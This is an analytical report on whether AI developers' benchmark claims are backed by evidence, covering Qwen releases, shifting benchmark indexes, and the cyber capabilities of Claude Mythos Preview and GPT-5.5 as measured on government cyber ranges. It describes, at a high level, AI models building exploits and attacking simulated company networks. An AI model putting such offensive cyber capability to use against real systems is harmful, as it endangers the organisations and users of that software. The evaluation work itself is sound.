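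A new release can make a ranking false, and Opus 5 probably came out after Alibaba made its claim, since it was not among the models Artificial Analysis ranked on 17 July. But without Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max would still have been fourth, behind three models that were all public on 19 July. The one-point gap to Kimi K3 is too small to mean much. Sol's three-point lead is harder to dismiss, because Artificial Analysis aims to test all models under the same conditions. These scores are for the August release, but the July preview is unlikely to have been stronger.

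The claim did better on narrower readings. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the model 1,301 points on Arena.ai's vision ranking, second only to Fable 5 with 1,315. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 14-point gap means that voters would prefer Fable 5's answer about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-14/400}} \approx 52\%$$

of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Alibaba could fairly have made this claim in July, had it limited the sentence to images and waited for the votes. Its lead developer, Shuai Bai, had in fact said that the model's multimodal understanding matched or beat the leading proprietary systems.

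Qwen3.8-Max also came close to Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of professional work, with 1,739 points to Fable 5's 1,743. Opus 5 was well ahead of both. On a test of handling bank customers' requests, Qwen3.8-Max scored 51.3%, the best result of any model.

Some of this came from doing more work per task. The Decoder reports that on GDPval-AA the model took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. An average task on the whole index cost $1.14, compared with $0.86 for Kimi K3. The model also guessed more. On a test of factual knowledge, both Qwen models answered about 31% of the questions correctly. Of the questions it didn't get right, Qwen3.8-Max gave wrong answers to 40% instead of declining to answer, up from 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. A buyer who needs reliable facts might prefer the older model, whatever the overall ranking.

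### Several products under one name

Outside researchers can only partly check the claim using the downloadable weights, because the weights are not the same product as the model people voted on. In July, The Next Web had expected the weights to let researchers check it.

| Version | Available from | Access | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 19 July | Alibaba's subscription and coding tools | Alibaba called it "continuously evolving" |
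| Qwen3.8-Max | Early August | Paid, online | Accepts images and video; a million tokens of context by default; built-in tools |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August | Download | Text only; always reasons before answering; 262,144 tokens of context unless the user extends it |
| Qwen3.8 Max (0902) | September | Paid, online | A later release without downloadable weights |

The second place in vision is the best independent support for Alibaba's claim, but nobody can reproduce it with the downloadable model, which doesn't accept images. The text scores are easier to check in principle, but the Qwen team's table lists them under "Qwen3.8-Max", the name of the paid version, even though the table appears on the page for the weights. A researcher who downloads the weights and gets a lower score would have to find out whether the tools missing from the download explain the difference. Few teams have the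 hardware to run the model at all, because its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes even at one byte each.

The preview is the hardest version to assess. Alibaba was still changing the model when it made its claim, so the August scores can't show how good the model was on 19 July.

### When the index itself changes

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives the older Qwen model 56.6 points on Artificial Analysis' index in May. By the middle of August the same model had 47, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index twice.

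An index of this kind is a weighted average,

$$I = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the model's score on test $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that test. If the tester replaces a test or changes a weight, the index changes for every model, including those whose developers have done nothing. Artificial Analysis (2026) did both on 16 June, in version 4.1. It replaced two agent tests with harder ones and put a new version of GDPval-AA on a different scale. These three tests now carried half the total weight. If a model scores 20 points lower on tests with half the weight, its index falls by ten points.

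Artificial Analysis also removed IFBench because it considered the test saturated. That would have hurt Qwen3.7-Max in particular, since Alibaba reports that it scored 79.1% there, compared with 62.2% for Opus 4.8. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell by about as much as Qwen3.7-Max, so the new agent tests probably account for most of the drop.

On 6 August, the day after evaluating Qwen3.8-Max, Artificial Analysis (2026) issued version 4.1.1, which updated the banking test and replaced the AI models that mark the answers on three other tests. The table shows the same models on all three versions, where scores exist. The last column combines figures from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* with those Artificial Analysis gave in August and September.

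| Model | Version 4.0 (May) | Version 4.1 (June to early August) | Version 4.1.1 (from 6 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 61 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | 56 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.6 | 46 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | – |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5 by four points in both versions that include it. Comparing its 58 in the last column with Fable 5's 60 in the middle one would wrongly give a gap of two points.

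Comparing scores across the first two columns leads to worse mistakes. Qwen3.8-Max's first score of 56 looks like a slight decline from Qwen3.7-Max's 56.6 in May, but the new model scored ten points higher than the old one on version 4.1. In July, SiliconANGLE quoted the 56.6 in its report on the preview. The number was correct for May, but a reader who compared it with Fable 5's current 60 would have thought Alibaba was within four points of the lead. The real gap was 14, so second place would have seemed much more plausible than it was.

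Scores from one version can't be converted to another by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Artificial Analysis described the August change as small, with most models moving by less than a point. But the top five all rose by more than a point, and Opus 4.8, which had been level with Qwen3.8-Max, ended up one point behind it.

Replacing saturated tests is reasonable, but the index changes often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight new versions between June and November 2026. The researcher Raschka, who republishes the scores in a gallery of models, therefore records the date he collected them and checks the index version before updating. If a company quotes an index score without its version, readers can't make that check.

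By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gave the September release 34 points on version 5.0.2 of the index, down from 58 for the August release. Both the model and the index had changed, so the drop doesn't show whether the September model was better or worse.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba made a narrower claim for its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that the model went on general sale on 16 November, five days after a limited preview began. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba placed it near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This claim is easier to test than "second only to Fable 5" because Alibaba named the rivals and limited the comparison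 to coding.

At launch, the comparison still came only from Alibaba. On its page for the September Qwen3.8 model, Artificial Analysis recommends Qwen4-Max as the replacement but gives no score for it. The day after the general release, Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI had taken second place on its index with the GPT-6.2 models. That doesn't contradict a claim about coding, but a claim to second place overall would have been out of date within a day.

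Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and said that smaller Qwen4 models would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but of the earlier Max models, which date back to January 2025, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights. Outsiders can pay to run their own coding tests on Qwen4-Max. But if Alibaba later changes the model, they will have no copy of the November version on which to check its launch claims.

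## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer's account of a model few could use

Few people who doubted Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview could test the model themselves, whereas anyone who doubted Alibaba's claims for Qwen4-Max could pay to use it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, published a system card of more than 200 pages and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic claimed a clear lead over its rivals, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had claimed only to be near the top. Mythos Preview then became a model for others to match, so what their later claims mean depends partly on how good it was.

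### Who could use it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

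The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Partners could judge its skill at that work but had no obvious way to recheck its scores in mathematics or general programming. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those scores. It was the first system card the company had published for a model it did not put on general sale.

### How Anthropic made its comparison

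The system card's main results table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic tested its own model, usually at maximum reasoning effort and averaged over five attempts. It took the rivals' scores from their developers' system cards or from public leaderboards. These are four of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Best rival | Lead in points |
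|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 77.8 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) | 20.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) | 6.9 |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.2 |

R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) counts wins across the whole system card. At least one of the 17 wins is over Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, and four of the 14 rows in the main table contain no rival's score. R&D World also writes that Anthropic used its own harness, which is true of some tests, but Anthropic used a public harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

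Mythos Preview's lead on GPQA Diamond is too small to mean anything. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad with six problems, is about one mark out of 42. Anthropic copied its marking method from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, and checked its set-up by giving Opus 4.6 the same problems. Anthropic measured 42.3% and MathArena 47.0%, a difference of nearly five percentage points, which is twice Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4.

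Three AI models marked the proofs, and two of them were Anthropic's, including Mythos Preview itself. This is less of a concern because Anthropic counted only the lowest of the three marks, so a lenient judge could not raise a score alone. The third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

Anthropic warns that the Terminal-Bench row is inexact because OpenAI used a specialised harness. Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 itself in OpenAI's Codex harness and got 68.3% under the standard limits. OpenAI had reported 75.1%, so changing the tester affected the score about as much as changing the model. When Anthropic repeated the test with corrected tasks and about four times as much time, Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%. This is better evidence of a lead than the row in the main table because both models had the same tasks and time limits, but Anthropic was still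 testing its own model against a competitor's. It left Gemini 3.1 Pro out because it could not reproduce that model's earlier results.

The 20-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is the most convincing of the four. Changing the harness had moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark by less than ten points, so a difference in harness probably does not explain the whole gap. Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview had memorised solutions from its training data. When Anthropic removed the suspect problems, the model's lead over Opus 4.6 on three SWE-bench tests shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic could run this check only on its own models, so the result does not cover the lead over GPT-5.4.

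Published scores from different testers can support a claim about a gap this large if each tester measured honestly, but they cannot rank closely matched models. Outsiders could rerun the tests on the two rivals, but not on Mythos Preview.

The cybersecurity chapter has a more serious gap. Anthropic gave the model's cyber skills as the main reason for withholding it, but the chapter compares those skills only with earlier Claude models, so the results can't show how far ahead of OpenAI or Google the model was. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in every attempt, but Anthropic says the test is too saturated to be informative.

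### The first government test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that later worked with CAISI on Kimi K3, supplied that comparison. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

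AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Both models had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expects that it would have scored higher with more tokens.

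Three successes are few. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 attempts had succeeded, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview by luck with probability

$$\binom{10}{3} \Big/ \binom{20}{3} = \frac{120}{1140} \approx 11\%$$

The average number of steps is therefore the more useful comparison, because it also draws on the attempts that fell short.

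AISI's ranges have no active defenders, lack defensive tools that real networks often have, and do not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

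AISI's result is the best early evidence that the model was ahead in at least one kind of cyber work, because an outside tester ran rival models on the same range. AISI apparently tested an early checkpoint, and the one partners received later did better.

### What partners reported

The organisations with access were mostly enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their statements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, said the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helps a company decide which ones to repair first. Amazon Web Services considered the model better than earlier ones.

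*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April and that Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but that claim covered several models, including OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June.

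Epoch AI cautions that these organisations were not neutral, because they were partners who received free credits. But their own engineers had to fix the reported bugs, so they were well placed to notice whether the bugs were real. Their reports are good evidence that the model found many genuine flaws, but weaker evidence that an older model would have missed them. Mozilla's count, for example, includes no comparable search by another model.

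### One flaw in curl

A less favourable account came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that he signed a contract to use the model but never got access. Someone else ran it on curl and sent him the report. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, according to the log he published under the username bagder, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026).

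The scan found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI also counts four false positives, while the founder of a competing company, commenting on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, counts three false positives and an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools, and called the excitement around it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

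The quality of curl's code can't be the whole explanation for how little Mythos found, because the model missed a good deal in May. A common reply is that curl had very little left to find, since its developers and outside auditors had checked it for decades and several AI scanners had recently been through it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, agrees that relentless work has made the code good, but adds that security problems remain. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one of the next releases fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after the Mythos scan, four of them of medium severity. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026, as Stenberg reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

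This still doesn't show that other tools were better. Many people worked for weeks to find the 18 flaws, whereas Mythos Preview scanned the code once, and Stenberg did not choose the operator's budget or harness. Curl is also a single project, and results from the much larger Firefox codebase suggested the opposite.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Critics most often cited an argument from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In April its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had given small, cheap models the code containing two flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

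But AISLE had already done much of the searching. It gave each model the one function that contained the flaw, with some background, whereas Anthropic had started from whole projects. AISLE's OpenBSD prompt also included a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on how the models would do without such help.

In a follow-up test suggested by a reader, AISLE gave seven of the models a repaired, safe version of the FreeBSD function. The models still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs. If a model reports a vulnerability in both versions, its correct answer on the original doesn't show that it can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

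False alarms matter much more in a real search, where nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a model flags every flawed function and also flags a share $f$ of the sound ones. If a share $b$ of all functions is flawed, the chance that a flagged function really has a flaw is

$$\frac{b}{b + f(1-b)}$$

If one function in 1,000 were flawed, then at AISLE's false-alarm rate of 13/19, only about one flag in 685 would be correct. That rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than a freshly repaired function. But even if the model wrongly flagged 5% of sound functions, only about one flag in 51 would be correct.

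Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested AISLE's argument more directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a complete answer in eight attempts per flaw. Fort followed his first test with a harder one in *System Over Model*, using a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, then has the model review its own findings several times. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in most runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

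| What the model received | Tester | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed function, with context or hints | AISLE | All 8 models recognised it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| The flawed function | Semgrep | The 3 American models recognised it in every attempt | No model explained it reliably |
| The whole file | Semgrep | No complete answer; GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 attempts | No complete answer; Qwen3.6-plus partly right in 1 of 8 |
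| The whole file, through AISLE's scanner | AISLE | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

So recognising a flaw in selected code is not the same as finding it unaided. AISLE's second test does show that a good harness can make up some of the difference, at least for the easier flaw. When Fort ran the scanner on all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, hundreds of findings survived its automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising with stronger coding assistants and reported several real bugs, all for less than $100 in model fees, excluding the reviewers' time. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside attempt to repeat the FreeBSD find with two open-weight models. That attempt also succeeded on a second run, but the flaw was buried among false positives.

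Semgrep's test also has a weakness as a defence of Mythos Preview. Its eight attempts with a plain prompt cost very little, while Fort puts the cost of Anthropic's search at tens of thousands of dollars. An older model might also have found the FreeBSD flaw with that much spent on it. Neither company ran Mythos Preview, so neither could compare it with a cheaper model on the same budget.

AISLE later pointed to stronger results. Fort says in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it found three more in FreeBSD. These are discoveries in real code, but according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the commercial system combines proprietary models with specially tuned open ones, so its successes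 don't show what small open models can do alone. They also don't show how many of Mythos Preview's discoveries AISLE would have missed.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Much of this dispute is about finding flaws, but Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, which Epoch AI separates. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to misuse the program. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender mostly needs to find the weaknesses.

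Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic's own tests support this conclusion. Given crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, Mythos Preview could build working exploits from four separate bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's normal protections for this test, so it does not show that the model could break into Firefox as people use it. AISLE hardly disputes this part of Anthropic's claim. Fort tested only whether small models could reason about exploits, and he accepts that building them may require a model like Mythos Preview.

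Epoch AI finds the evidence on discovery much less clear. It counted published flaws of high or critical severity at 21 organisations that had used the model. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise began at the same time as Project Glasswing.

The trouble is that spending rose at the same time. The number of flaws found, $F$, depends on how much effort goes into the search, $E$, and on how many flaws each unit of effort yields, $y$:

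$$F = E \times y, \qquad \frac{F_1}{F_0} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} \times \frac{y_1}{y_0}$$

Only the yield is evidence about the model. If the organisations put in 3.6 times as much effort in May, that could explain the whole increase without any improvement in yield. If they only doubled their effort, the yield rose by about 80%. Anthropic's credits alone were worth up to $100 million, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme, but nobody has published how much effort the 21 organisations put in before and after. A search also tends to yield less as the easy flaws run out, so extra spending may explain less of the rise than this simple formula implies.

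Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* illustrates the same difficulty. It contrasts the roughly 500 zero-days that Opus 4.6 had found with Mythos Preview's far larger total, but doesn't give the cost of either search. A fair test would give both models the same code and the same budget, then count the flaws that the software's maintainers confirm. XBOW, a security company with access to the model, ran the closest thing to such a test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. This favours Anthropic's claim, though XBOW's test is private and Epoch AI could not confirm its details.

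Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview to be very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but says earlier models were already good at this. It thinks the improvement is mainly in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which would save human reviewers a lot of work. The curl scan is weak support for this view. It produced few false alarms, but they made up a large share of the report, as the maintainers accepted only one of the five reported vulnerabilities.

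### Publicity and caution

Stenberg was not the only one to suspect a publicity exercise. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, though the essay notes that he advises AISLE. Anthropic benefited from the attention. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell makes its developer look far ahead, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise. Project Glasswing also introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for, at five times the price of Opus 4.6.

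Anthropic says it restricted the model because attackers would gain too much if they had it before defenders had used it to repair important software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that rivals would have similar models in six to 18 months. If he was right, a head start for defenders would be valuable. Anthropic also said it wanted to release models of this strength once it had better safeguards, and it later did so. By October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals through three tiers of access. This record fits Anthropic's explanation, though a company interested mainly in sales could have followed the same plan.

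Other facts also fit more than one motive. Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it may have given up less revenue than the word "withheld" suggests. The system card states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction. That could mean Anthropic was more careful than its rules required, or that it was free to choose whatever release suited it. OpenAI was preparing a restricted release of a similar model at the same time, which suggests that it shared Anthropic's worry, but it also had the same commercial incentives.

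A company seeking publicity would be tempted to overstate a model's abilities, and so would a cautious one, because it would rather warn too early than too late. Whichever motive Anthropic had, AISI's measurements of the model's abilities deserve more weight than the company's description of them as a leap.

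## GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview: an independent finding of parity and its revision

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced its restricted model, Mythos Preview. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had reached "a similar level of performance on our cyber evaluations" to Mythos Preview (quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*, 2026). This comparison came from a government body that had given both models the same tasks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic could not offer such evidence for their own claims. But two weeks later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the two models no longer looked equal.

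### The April scores

AISI's suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time (±8.0 points) and Mythos Preview 68.6% (±8.7 points), according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, so the top two were close together and well ahead of the rest. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Neither model could complete the second range, Cooling Tower.

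AISI produced other scores for the same two models that spring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card contains AISI's pre-launch results, and AISI had already published its first test of Mythos Preview.

| | First results | 30 April | 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, expert tasks | 66.7% | 71.4% | – |
| Mythos Preview, expert tasks | 73% | 68.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
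| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | Not completed | Not completed | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |

It is unclear why Mythos Preview's expert score fell from 73% to 68.6%. AISI may have rerun the tasks or changed how it marked them. The percentages fit a set of 21 expert tasks with five runs each, 105 runs in all. If so, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, while GPT-5.5 had 75 on 30 April, three more than Mythos Preview's revised count and two fewer than its first. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that one model's score can change between tests by more than the reported gap between two models, as both models' scores did here.

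### What the margins allow

How much the expert scores can show depends on what AISI's ± means. A tester may report either a 95% margin or one standard error, which is about half as wide. The system card offers a clue. It reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of ±12.9 points. That is 19 tasks out of 21, for which the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.905 \times 0.095}{20}} \approx 0.129$$

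So the margins in the system card are 95% margins. The card also gives GPT-5.5's average success rate a margin of ±15.9, twice the ±8.0 that AISI published on 30 April for a similar score. The April figures are therefore probably single standard errors. But AISI could have changed its method in between, so both readings are worth working out.

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 11.8 points. These are the resulting ranges for GPT-5.5's lead, which AISI measured at 2.8 points:

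| Meaning of ± | 95% interval | 90% interval | Smallest margin that gives equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin | −9 to +15 | −7 to +13 | 13 points |
| One standard error | −20 to +26 | −17 to +22 | 23 points |

Every interval includes zero, so the scores don't show that either model was better. Showing that the two were equivalent requires a different test. If AISI had decided beforehand to count a difference of up to ten points as "similar", about half of GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.4, the whole 90% interval would have to lie between −10 and +10 to keep the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. It doesn't on either reading. On the more likely reading, AISI could declare the two equivalent only with a margin of about 23 points, which is so wide that GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 would also count as small.

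AISI could probably narrow these intervals by comparing the models task by task, because it gave both the same tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a question-by-question comparison is more powerful than a comparison of averages. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so it adds less noise to the difference between them. But this comparison requires the result for each task, so readers who have only the two averages can't make it.

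The larger problem is that there are only 21 expert tasks. Running each one five times makes the score for that task more precise but gives little evidence of how the models would do on other tasks. By Singh's formula, if the models disagreed on 30% of tasks, an equivalence test with a ten-point margin and one attempt per task would need 186 tasks. AISI's whole suite, including the easy tasks, has about half that many.

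### The newer checkpoint

The counts from The Last Ones are even less informative. Fisher's exact test gives the probability (p) that two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Five successes across two sets of ten attempts can't be split more evenly than two and three, so p is 1. This isn't evidence that the models are equal. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from GPT-5.5 being 26 percentage points ahead to Mythos Preview being 44 points ahead.

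The average number of steps completed is more useful, and in April it suggested a tie, with both models at about 22. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from early May, reports that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. So although Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, that was a smaller advance than it sounded.

On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Epoch AI identifies this checkpoint as the one that Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April. So by the time AISI announced parity, partners had been using a stronger Mythos Preview for three weeks. The parity finding was accurate for the checkpoint AISI had tested, but readers naturally took it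 to be about the model in use.

Shah (2026), covering the revision in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. But if Epoch AI is right about the checkpoints, the partners' model had not changed in May, and AISI had only just tested it.

The new counts look decisive, but they are still small. Taking GPT-5.5's April result, six successes against two give

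$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{8}} = 2 \times \frac{10{,}695}{125{,}970} \approx 0.17$$

Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in six. In its May post, AISI changed GPT-5.5's count from two successes to three without explaining why, which weakens the evidence further.

| Comparison | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | p |
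|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April count for GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.17 |
| The Last Ones, May count for GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Both ranges, April count | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.03 |
| Both ranges, May count | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.07 |

The last two rows combine the ranges in a single exact test, which still compares the models only within each range. Neither range alone is convincing evidence of a difference, but together they make luck a much less plausible explanation. AISI had only these two ranges at the time, so it could not have picked the favourable ones. Still, one extra success by GPT-5.5 moves the combined result across the usual 5% threshold. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts per model on one range, each using up to 100 million tokens, to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one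 of 30%.

Mythos Preview's older checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the difference between its two checkpoints on that range also has a p-value of 0.37. The claim that the newer checkpoint was better than either its predecessor or GPT-5.5 therefore depends on several tests producing the same ranking.

### Tests that were too easy

The models looked equal in April and early May partly because several of the available tests were close to saturated. The clearest example is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from descriptions, though analysts disagree about whether it is saturated. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats the test as unsaturated because both scores are well below 100%, and calls it the best evidence against a large jump in ability.

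Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the highest attainable score is no more than 95%, and it suspects the true limit is lower. When any crash counts, leading models succeed in more than 95% of the tasks. Many of their failures under the normal rules may thus come from triggering a flaw other than the intended one, and the instructions don't make it very clear that this is forbidden.

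The disagreement matters because the meaning of a small gap depends on the attainable maximum. If the maximum is 95%, Mythos Preview solved 87.5% of the solvable tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 86.1%, so Mythos Preview's odds of solving such a task are 1.1 times GPT-5.5's. If the maximum were 84%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the shares would be 98.9% and 97.4%, and Mythos Preview's odds would be 2.5 times GPT-5.5's. The same gap of 1.3 points could therefore reflect a trivial difference or a large one, and nobody knows the maximum precisely enough to say which. Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing because it comes from examining how models fail as well as how often.

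AISI had similar trouble with its own capture-the-flag tasks, which were not long enough to show where either model would start to fail. One of AISI's measures is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. To keep this measurable, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a low limit for current models. Even within it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of more than eight hours in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

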